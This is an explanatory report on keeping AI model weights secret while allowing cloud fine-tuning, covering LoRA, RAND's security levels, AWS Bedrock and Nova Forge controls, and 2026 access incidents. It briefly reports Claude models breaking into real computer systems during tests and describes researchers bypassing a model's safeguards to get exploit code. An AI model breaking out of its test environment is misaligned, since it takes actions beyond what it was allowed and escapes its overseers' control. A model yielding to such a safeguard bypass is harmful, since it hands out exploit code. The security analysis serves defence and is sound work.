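# Controlling who can fine-tune cloud-hosted AI models while keeping their weights secret

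## Weights, fine-tuning and the ways to limit access

Companies that build large AI models often want other organisations to adapt them. A hospital group may need a model that writes in its own record format, and a bank may need one that knows its products. Adapting a model in this way means training it further, and the simplest way to allow that is to hand over a copy, as the publishers of open models do. An owner who wants to keep the model secret instead has the customer supply data and settings, runs the training on machines the customer cannot inspect, and lets the customer use the result. Cloud providers, AI companies and academic researchers have built several versions of this arrangement. All of them face the difficulty that, in practice, a computer must read a model to train it.

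### What weights are and why their theft is final

A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets their values. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

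Most of a developer's spending goes into producing the weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a finished model. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the order and layout of its operations, but RAND warned that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

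A company cannot disable stolen weights the way it can disable a stolen password by changing it. The weights run on any suitable machine without contacting the owner, and retraining the original does not affect the stolen copy. Whoever holds the copy can duplicate it, remove its safety training and ignore every rule of use. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

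### One step of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, put the usual size at a few hundred to several thousand examples. The training program works through them in batches and repeats the same four operations each time:

1. In the forward pass, the model reads an example and predicts each next token. At every layer it multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to get an output, y = Wx.
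2. The program then computes the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For language models the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.
3. In the backward pass, the program finds the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Write ȳ for the gradient at a layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then ȳxᵀ, and the layer passes x̄ = Wᵀȳ back to the layer before it.
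4. The update moves each weight a little against its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight of 0.8300 whose gradient is 2.0 becomes 0.8298.

Two details of this arithmetic cause most of the later problems. First, the matrix W appears in both the forward and the backward pass, so the machine needs the true values of the weights twice in every step. Second, the gradient ȳxᵀ includes the customer's data, x, so anyone who sees the gradients can learn something about the data. Du and colleagues describe an attack, FILM, that recovered whole sentences from the gradient updates exchanged between parties training a model together.

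### LoRA in numbers

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that trains far fewer weights and now underlies many commercial services. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, meaning that it can be written as the product of two thin matrices. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number that the user chooses. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

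A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an ordinary size, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 values, so LoRA trains 131,072 values instead of 16.8 million, or one for every 128 weights in the matrix. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices, which shrank the checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA trains fewer parameters but still needs the whole base model during training, so its savings are less useful than they seem to an owner who wants to keep the weights secret. GPT-3 still needed 350 gigabytes of accelerator memory during LoRA training, down from 1.2 terabytes for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that, for a square matrix with N rows, one full fine-tuning step takes 3N² multiplications per input vector and one LoRA step takes 2N² + 6Nr. In the example above,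 that is 50.3 million for full fine-tuning and 33.9 million for LoRA, and nearly all of the LoRA multiplications involve the frozen base weights.

LoRA does keep the fine-tuned changes separate from the base weights. The adapter (A and B) is a small file that doesn't contain the base weights and is useless to anyone who lacks the base model. One server can also use a single copy of the base model with many customers' adapters, so there are fewer copies to guard. Merging an adapter into the model removes this separation. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from the merged matrix recovers W₀, which makes it easy to switch tasks. A thief who also has the adapter could recover the base weights the same way, so a merged checkpoint needs the same protection as the original.

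Small adapters can still be effective. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, even an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, matched full fine-tuning. Allowing only adapters therefore limits the size of the file a customer produces much more than it limits what the customer can teach the model.

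### Three parties and their secrets

A fine-tuning job usually involves a model owner, a customer and a host, though an owner with its own data centre may also be the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the interests of the same three parties when a customer only uses a model. The owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the customer and the host, while the customer wants to hide its data from the owner and the host. The host has little to hide, but it needs to convince the other two that it cannot see their secrets.

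Fine-tuning makes this harder because a fully tuned model holds secrets of both the owner and the customer, and neither can publish it without exposing the other's. Customers' training sets often contain medical records or confidential legal documents. Du and colleagues review attacks that query the tuned model to test whether a given record was in the training data, or to extract passages from that data. Several of these attacks work better when the attacker has the base model for comparison.

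During a job, the weights may exist in readable form in more places than the word "file" suggests:

- in storage, where the base model sits on disk. Encryption helps here, but anyone who can use the key can read the file, and a forgotten backup may have no encryption at all;
- in the host computer's main memory, through which the file often passes on its way to the accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic;
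- in the accelerators' own memory, for as long as the job lasts, and on the cables between accelerators when the model is too large for one chip;
- in checkpoints, which the training program saves at intervals so that a crash does not waste the work. Under full fine-tuning, every checkpoint is a complete model;
- in logs and diagnostic files. An ordinary training log records little more than the loss, but a memory dump after a crash can contain the weights themselves.

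The Amazon Web Services guide *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* explains that a tuning job reads its input from the customer's storage and writes its metrics back there. It advises the customer to encrypt both the input and metrics locations and to log every access.

### Permissions and encryption

A long-established way to limit access is to check each request against a rule. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for the US standards agency NIST, defined a form of access control in which requests are decided based on attributes of the person asking, the object, the operation and, in some cases, the circumstances. A limited permission to fine-tune a model has the same four parts. For example, the claims team at an insurer (identity) may start a training job (action) on one named base model (resource), provided the request comes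 from the company's network before the end of March (condition). The rule grants nothing else, so the team cannot download the model or copy it to another account.

Real systems follow this pattern closely. AWS's *IAM JSON policy element reference* lists the elements of a rule as principal, action, resource and an optional condition. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* lists starting a customisation job as a separate action, which a rule can tie to particular models. Because rules can treat each action separately, an owner can permit training and refuse export.

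Such rules tend to fail when permissions are combined. A user who can both run full fine-tuning and export their own custom models can obtain a complete set of weights, even though each permission looks harmless on its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "composition attack" for combining individually authorised operations to carry data out, and reports that current AI accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

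Permissions also don't stop people who bypass the system that checks them, such as a technician who pulls a disk from a rack or an administrator who reads a server's memory directly. Three kinds of encryption address this. Encryption at rest protects the file on disk, and encryption in transit protects it on the network. Both are routine, but neither protects the model once the training program loads and decrypts it. Encryption in use is meant to cover that gap, and NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* presents it as the purpose of the security features in the company's recent chips. The term is slightly misleading, because in the accelerator designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the chip decrypts the weights and keeps them unencrypted in its private memory. Isolation protects them at that point, so their secrecy depends heavily on how well the chip resists someone with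 physical access to it.

That isolated area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware blocks even the operating system from reading the TEE's memory, switches off debugging tools, and signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the code running inside. An owner can then have the decryption key released only to code they have approved.

Computing on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the chip. With homomorphic encryption, a machine adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not yet fast enough for running large models. Fine-tuning needs even more computation, because a training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

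Stand-in models avoid the problem by never sending the real weights. The owner gives the customer an emulator, which is a compressed imitation of part of the model. The customer trains an adapter against it, and the adapter then goes into the real model. How well this works depends on making the emulator close enough to the original for training but too poor to be worth stealing.

### RAND's scale of attackers

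Whether any of these measures is enough depends on the attacker. For a 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. The table lists those attackers' resources, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
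|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups; insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

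The definitions are worded more cautiously at the higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations in its row. RAND also offered the measures under each level as benchmarks and said they were not a compliance standard.

Insiders first appear in RAND's scale at SL3. They usually have far less money and skill than a criminal group, but they start with access. A customer with permission to fine-tune is in a similar position, though further from the machines, and RAND included customer fine-tuning among the settings that need protection. At SL3, RAND mainly requires that authorised people access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. This is feasible because, as RAND observed, most work with a model does not require free read access to the full weights. For example, a person can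 order a fine-tuning run without reading any of the weights, because only the training program needs to read them all.

SL4 adds confidential computing (the use of TEEs) and a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave. Such a limit is useful because the weights are large. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days to copy out, while a 35-megabyte adapter would take 35 seconds. RAND's experts still disagreed about the limit; some thought it extremely useful, and others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They disagreed as sharply about whether an owner must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer.

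Three publications updated the scale in 2026. In March, Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, intended to let AI companies reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft places fine-tuning inside "weight enclaves", which run only signed code and sit within a network that has no outside connection. In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the 2024 levels "weight security levels", kept the attacker definitions, and added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which can leak through a conversation. The largest change came in August, when RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that SL5 facilities can be built now with proven technology, if their operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. In 2024, RAND had written that SL5 was "currently not possible".

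Neither route to SL5 easily accommodates outside customers who upload data over the internet. The August design protects models that have finished training, and the March draft isolates its network from the outside world. SL4 currently looks like the highest level a commercial fine-tuning service can realistically reach, and reaching it already requires protecting weights while they are in use.

### Three questions for every case

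Since an arrangement can be strict in one respect and careless in another, it helps to put three questions to each one separately.

The model's owner decides to trust a company or a person, but the system identifies users by an account or a key. If someone steals or borrows the key, or obtains the account under a false name, every later control will work as designed but for the wrong user.

Keeping the weights secret does not stop a customer from fine-tuning the model to behave in ways the owner forbids. To guard against this, the owner has to inspect the training data, test the tuned model, or restrict where it runs.

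The most serious loss is a customer taking a readable copy of the base model, or a merged checkpoint that amounts to one. Losing an adapter is much less serious. A customer who takes no files still has the model's answers and could use them to train a new model to imitate it. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, in its list of attacks.

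## Amazon Bedrock and Nova Forge: training in accounts the customer cannot enter

Amazon Bedrock is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that rents out Amazon's own AI models and those of other companies, such as Anthropic. Bedrock offers managed fine-tuning for some of these models, in which AWS does the training and keeps the weights. It keeps customers and model providers apart mainly by using AWS accounts. An account holds machines, files and user identities that nobody outside it can reach without permission. AWS puts each provider's models into an account that neither the customer nor the provider can enter.

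### The Model Deployment Account

According to AWS's *Data protection* page for Bedrock, the Bedrock team owns and runs a Model Deployment Account for each model provider in each Region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). Once a provider has delivered a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software inside the account. The provider has no access to the account, so it cannot read Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the answers they get.

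This protects the model owner and the customer from each other. A hospital can tune another company's model on patient records without that company seeing them, but the company cannot check what the hospital taught the model. AWS (2026) promises in its service terms that third-party providers cannot access a customised model, and that anything it tells a provider about a customer's usage will leave out the customer's content. To catch misuse, the owner therefore depends on AWS's automated checks for harmful content, which can also look for violations of the owner's own rules.

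AWS also sells access to Anthropic's models through Claude Platform on AWS. Customers of this service authorise AWS to send their content to Anthropic for processing outside AWS. Because Anthropic handles their prompts itself, they give up the separation that Bedrock provides.

AWS creates a deployment account for every Region, so each Region where a model is sold adds another place to guard. A model sold in ten Regions needs ten accounts and presumably ten copies of the weights.

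### One job from request to deployment

Suppose an insurer wants a model that summarises claims in its own format. An administrator sets up a service role, an identity Bedrock uses to act for the insurer, and lets that role read the storage bucket with the training examples. An employee then sends Bedrock a CreateModelCustomizationJob request that names the base model, the role, the data and a location for the results. If the employee's permissions allow the request, Bedrock reads the examples and trains the model on machines that AWS runs.

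Bedrock sends the metrics to the insurer's own storage but stores the custom model in a bucket that AWS controls, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. The insurer gets an identifier for the model, which its software uses to send prompts to Bedrock and receive answers, much as it would with an ordinary model.

Reinforcement learning needs more contact between AWS and the customer, because the model's answers have to be scored during training. AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* gives a sample permission that lets the training job call one named function in the customer's account, which receives the answers and returns scores. The insurer can keep its scoring method private, and the weights stay with AWS.

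AWS states that Bedrock keeps none of the training data once the job ends and uses it for nothing else. The tuned model may still repeat parts of the data in its answers. AWS advises customers to filter out confidential material before training. A customer who forgets has to delete the custom model, filter the data and train again.

### What the customer's key controls

Bedrock encrypts every custom model in storage. By default it uses a key that AWS owns, which the customer cannot manage or audit. The customer can instead choose a customer-managed key in the AWS Key Management Service (KMS), which stores keys and uses them to encrypt and decrypt data on request.

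When a customer-managed key protects the model, Bedrock requests a data key from KMS. KMS returns two copies of the data key, one readable and one encrypted under the customer's key, which never leaves KMS. Bedrock encrypts the model with the readable copy and keeps the encrypted copy. To decrypt the model later, Bedrock needs KMS to decrypt that copy, which KMS does only while the customer permits it.

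The permission is a grant, a record attached to the key that names who may use it and for which operations. When the insurer's job starts, Bedrock creates a primary grant for checking that the key is valid, generating data keys, decrypting them and creating further grants. The primary grant lasts until the insurer deletes the custom model. Bedrock also creates a secondary grant for each background task, such as training, copying the model or setting up reserved computing capacity. A secondary grant cannot be used to create further grants, and Bedrock retires it as soon as the task is done.

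The insurer can stop Bedrock from opening the custom model at any time, without AWS's agreement, by revoking the grant or rewriting the key's policy. A policy change may take a short while to spread through KMS. The insurer can also see Bedrock's requests to KMS in its activity logs.

A key policy can also give the insurer's staff different permissions. AWS gives the role that tunes a model all four operations and the role that uses it only decryption. Bedrock stores a small piece of encrypted text beside the model and tests whether a user's role can decrypt it. An employee who is allowed to call the model but not to use the key will fail this test.

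The insurer controls the key to a file that contains someone else's weights, but it cannot use the key without the file, which sits in a bucket that AWS controls. AWS also recommends limiting the key to requests made through Bedrock, but the insurer writes the key's policy and could leave that condition out. Keeping the base model from the insurer therefore depends on the bucket's permissions. The key gives the insurer control over its own tuned version, and revoking the key does not affect the base model or other customers' versions.

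### Nova Forge and its earlier checkpoints

Amazon both owns and hosts its Nova models. Customers can tune them on Bedrock or on SageMaker, an AWS training service that gives customers more control over the process. In December 2025 AWS added Nova Forge, which goes further than ordinary fine-tuning. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, subscribers can get checkpoints from three phases of Nova's development: pre-training on large volumes of general data, mid-training on more selected material, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions.

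Early checkpoints appeal to customers with a lot of specialist data. Training a finished model on such data alone may cause it to lose general skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Forge customers can start from a stage when the model still learns new subjects readily, and mix their own data with data Amazon has selected. An early checkpoint is riskier for the owner to share, because it has had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and gives a competitor a better starting point for a different product.

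Some large companies have accepted these terms, even though they don't receive the weights. On AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* page, the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries reports that its version of Nova 2 Lite, tuned on its own codebase, beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on a function-calling test. Reddit reports replacing several content-moderation models with one. These are testimonials on a sales page, but they suggest that a customer can get much of the benefit of deep customisation without holding the weights.

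### What each restriction prevents

A company must apply to use Forge. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, an administrator requests access in the SageMaker console and waits for an email from the Nova team. The guide gives no criteria for approval. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* adds that the applicant must sign in under a role with one of two very broad sets of permissions, so a junior employee should not be able to subscribe the company by accident. The approval step limits the early checkpoints to approved companies, but it is less useful against an intruder with stolen credentials, who inherits any approval the account already has.

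After approval, the customer adds a tag, forge-subscription with the value true, to the role under which its training jobs run. The tag lets the customer decide which of its jobs may reach the Forge checkpoints. It cannot protect Amazon from the customer, because the customer writes it. Anyone in the company with permission to tag roles can extend that access to other jobs.

The remaining restrictions apply to Nova training on SageMaker in general, and several concern the machines. SageMaker offers two ways to train. In a training job, AWS sets up the machines and shuts them down afterwards. With HyperPod, the customer creates and manages a lasting cluster, which would normally give its administrators wide powers over the machines. Nova training on HyperPod must therefore run in a restricted instance group, a set of machines that AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker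 AI* calls a "specialized isolated environment". The customer can then run its own cluster without the usual control over the part that holds Amazon's weights.

AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod* lists six servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, for fine-tuning Nova Pro, whether the customer trains an adapter or the full model. Amazon has to keep customers out of the memory of all 48 chips while still letting them see whether the job is running properly. In March 2026 AWS added dashboards for this purpose. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now provides comprehensive observability for Restricted Instance Groups* (2026) lists measurements such as GPU use, processor load and the traffic between chips, which show how hard the machines are working and do not include the weights.

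Customers who use training jobs cannot log in to the machines either. SSH, the usual tool for opening a command line on a remote computer, does not work there, and AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* gives "security controls" as the reason. With a command line, a customer might copy the weights from disk or memory to its own storage. The restriction also prevents engineers from checking memory and GPU statistics on the machine when a job goes wrong. AWS gives the same reason for disabling warm pools, a SageMaker feature that keeps a machine running between jobs to save start-up time. AWS does not elaborate, but a machine left running could still have the previous job's weights on it.

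The ban on merging adapters looks more like a missing feature than a security measure. Customers cannot train several LoRA adapters and merge them into the base model, so they cannot combine separately trained skills in one model. AWS gives no reason beyond a lack of support. A merged checkpoint needs as much protection as the base model, but Amazon must already have a way to protect complete models, because Nova customers can also choose full fine-tuning.

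### Who controls the key to a Nova model

AWS stores the finished weights from Nova training in its own buckets, as it does with Bedrock's custom models. The customer's control over encryption depends on where the model was trained.

| Where the customer trains | Where AWS keeps the weights | Who controls the encryption key |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | A bucket that AWS controls | AWS by default, or the customer if it supplies a key |
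| SageMaker training jobs (Nova) | An output bucket that Amazon owns | AWS, or the customer if it supplies a key |
| SageMaker HyperPod (Nova) | A service-managed bucket | AWS only |

The September 2025 version of AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* ruled out customers' own keys. AWS's more recent *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* allows them for training jobs, provided the customer supplies the same key again when training the model further or moving it into Bedrock. For HyperPod, AWS still lists only keys that SageMaker manages.

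HyperPod customers thus have the most freedom in how they train but the least control over the stored result. They have no key to revoke if they have a dispute with AWS, and they must contact AWS Support to have their files removed from the service-managed bucket, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization FAQs*. This arrangement is the simplest for Amazon, which owns Nova's weights, because no customer helps protect the files that contain them.

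### Whether the customer can take the weights away

AWS's marketing gives a different impression from its technical documents. AWS promises on its product page that "Every model you build stays yours" and that custom models remain in the customer's AWS account. A reader could easily take this to mean that the customer gets the model as a file. The promise may be literally true for some of the models advertised, because the page also covers open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma, whose base weights anyone can download.

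AWS does not let customers take Nova's model data out of its services. It says this most plainly about a format called Restricted Model Package. AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* states that customers cannot download, export or directly view the model data and can use it only within authorised AWS services. The customer's account holds an identifier for the package and controls who may use it, while the files stay in storage that AWS manages. So far, AWS produces these packages only from multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from tasks that take several steps.

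For other Nova training, AWS keeps the checkpoints in its own buckets and lists evaluation, further training and deployment as their uses. Its service terms forbid customers to extract or derive the model weights of its AI services, including Bedrock, the Nova models and Nova Forge. The terms give the customer "exclusive use" of the customised model. "Yours" therefore means that no other customer may use the model, but it does not include the right to run it elsewhere.

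The software company WorkOS reached the same conclusion about raw weights in a blog post, but its statement that Forge models run only on Bedrock is out of date. Since February 2026, customers can also run them on SageMaker servers they choose, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models*. The sample code there loads the model from a location named "your-bucket-name", but this placeholder is weak evidence that customers keep the files when the explicit terms indicate otherwise. The same sample runs Amazon's own software on the server and turns on network isolation, which cuts the program off from outside connections.

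AWS has scheduled a feature for the third quarter of 2026 that would let a new training job start from a Restricted Model Package. According to AWS, the job's training code would receive the model files as if they came from ordinary storage, without exposing the checkpoint to the customer. Any program that receives the files can read them, so their secrecy would depend on who writes the training code and where it can send its output.

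AWS relies mostly on contracts to guard against distillation, in which a customer trains an imitation on the model's answers. Its terms forbid customers from generating content to train another AI model unless the service permits it. The Anthropic terms reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* also forbid training competing models and duplicating the service.

Keeping the weights in its own buckets lets AWS monitor how customers use the trained model. For Forge models on SageMaker, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that look for harmful content in prompts and answers. No person reads either. If the classifiers find a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer to explain, and it may suspend a customer that does not cooperate. AWS could not do any of this if the model ran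 on the customer's own machines. The checks begin only at deployment, so they do not stop a customer from training on harmful data.

### A rule for the customer's own staff

The controls so far restrict the customer as a whole. A customer's administrator can add rules for individual employees. One published example concerns SageMaker JumpStart, a catalogue of ready-made models. Some of these are gated, which means that AWS keeps them in private buckets and a user must accept a licence before using them. By default, as AWS's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models* explains, a user who accepts the licence can also fine-tune the model. A single employee could therefore start training on a model that the company's lawyers have never looked at. To prevent this, an administrator can attach the following rule to the employee's role:

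```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "sagemaker:CreateTrainingJob",
"Resource": "*",
"Condition": {
  "Bool": { "sagemaker:DirectGatedModelAccess": "true" }
}
```

- **Effect.** The rule refuses requests. AWS gives a refusal priority over any permission, so it holds even if another policy allows the employee to do everything in SageMaker.
- **Action.** It applies only to requests to start a training job. The employee can still view old jobs or call a model that is already running.
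- **Resource.** The asterisk covers every resource. The resource here is the new training job, which cannot identify the base model, so the rule needs another way to single out gated models.
- **Condition.** The rule takes effect only if the request goes directly to a gated model. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* defines this condition key for exactly that purpose.

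The administrator attaches the rule to a role, so it covers whoever uses that role without naming a person. If an employee at the insurer tries to tune a gated model, the condition is true and AWS refuses the request. The rule has no effect if the employee trains a model from scratch on the insurer's data, because the condition is then false. Whether that job may start depends on other policies, since a Deny rule never grants permission. For staff who need particular gated models, AWS recommends a curated hub, which is a private catalogue to which the administrator adds only approved models.

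The rule leaves other routes open. HyperPod obtains gated models through temporary download links, and the rule does not cover the separate action of creating those links. AWS's *AmazonSageMakerHyperPodGatedModelAccess*, a ready-made policy from January 2026, grants permission to create them. An administrator who wants to keep staff away from gated models altogether must restrict that action too. Gating in JumpStart is mainly a matter of licensing, since handing out download links controls who may have a model but does much less to keep its weights secret.

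Another weakness is that a training job runs with the permissions of an execution role, not those of the employee who starts it. The employee needs a permission called PassRole to hand that role to SageMaker. Employees who are allowed to pass a powerful role can start a job that reads data they could not open themselves. Restricting who can start jobs therefore does little unless the administrator also restricts which roles they can pass.

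Keeping the weights secret depends on restrictions the customer cannot change, so a model owner should not rely on the customer's own rules. The insurer's administrator wrote the rule and can delete it in a minute, perhaps for good reasons or under pressure from a manager. The same administrator cannot give the insurer access to Amazon's buckets or log in to a Nova training machine, because Amazon controls those restrictions. The customer's own rules do help it manage its staff and limit the damage from a stolen password.

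### What the owner must take on trust

None of these controls keeps the weights from AWS itself. AWS runs the machines that hold the weights in readable form, so it is technically able to copy them. This hardly matters when Amazon tunes its own Nova models, since it is both owner and host. But a third-party provider on Bedrock has placed its weights with a company that also sells competing models, and the insiders who pose the greatest risk to that provider are AWS employees.

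The protection rests partly on AWS's promise, in its terms, not to access or use a customised model except where necessary to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Outside auditors also examine AWS's controls against standards such as SOC 2, which gives much stronger assurance than the company's word alone. But auditors test a sample of procedures over a period, so a model owner cannot learn from their reports which program opened its weights on a particular day.

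The key grants do not provide that evidence either. In AWS's published sample log entry, the recipient of the grant is bedrock.amazonaws.com. KMS checks that a request comes from Bedrock, and any program that AWS runs as part of Bedrock can pass that check, including a new version. For third-party models, only AWS and the customer can control the key to a custom version. A model owner that wanted its own proof would need a key service that checks an attestation of the exact code before releasing the key.

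## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 US order: knowing who is behind an account

Amazon can block customers from the files that hold Nova's weights, but it identifies them only by their accounts, passwords and keys. Two events in 2026 tested whether an AI company can limit access to the people it intends. In April, outsiders reportedly gained access to a model that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Both events involved using models, not fine-tuning them, and nobody reported a theft of weights, but fine-tuning services also identify customers by their accounts and credentials.

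### The Mythos Preview breach

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and reports around 40 further organisations.

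Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of its announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly used that person's credentials and drew on information from an earlier data breach at another company to work out where to find the model.

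Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. The starting date, the route and the group's habits all come from Bloomberg, which relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that these people could reach the model in April, but little evidence of how long they had been able to or what they had used it for. The source also said that the group avoided hacking tasks and could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, but neither claim has been publicly confirmed.

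Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, announces security changes after separate incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The weak point was again an outside party, whose misconfigured evaluation environment had left the models connected to the internet.

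David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised by the April breach. He points out in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that some 40 partner companies probably meant thousands of people with access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, which is a guess, but his estimate of how many people had access is sound. Anthropic had chosen a few dozen organisations, and each of them then chose people Anthropic did not know.

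If Bloomberg's account is right, the credential was genuine and belonged to someone the contractor had hired. The group had to search for the model, so the credential may well have given access to more than that person's work required. Cloud permission policies can limit each user to specific models. With such a policy in place, knowing the model's location would not have helped anyone who lacked permission to use it.

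### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's foreign employees in the United States.

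Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address, a payment card and a US internet connection do not reveal a person's citizenship. Blocking access from other countries would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

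Anthropic also had no direct contact with many of the people it would have had to check. It sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and business customers build them into products with their own users. A nationality rule would therefore have required checks at every company between Anthropic and the user. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users.

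The government was concerned about what Fable 5 would do for its users, but the first remedy restricted who could use it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later trained a classifier that it reports blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The dispute ended after Anthropic had changed the safeguards, and no one had worked out how to check users' nationality.

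### From nationality to a list of employers

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a letter exempting a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 institutions, and quotes the exemption as applying to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

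This wording made the rule far easier to apply. Anthropic no longer had to find out whether an engineer at a listed bank was Canadian, just whether the engineer worked there, which the bank could check against its payroll. The quoted text mentions employees but does not say whether a listed company could give a foreign contractor access. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, so it also had to limit access to those on a list.

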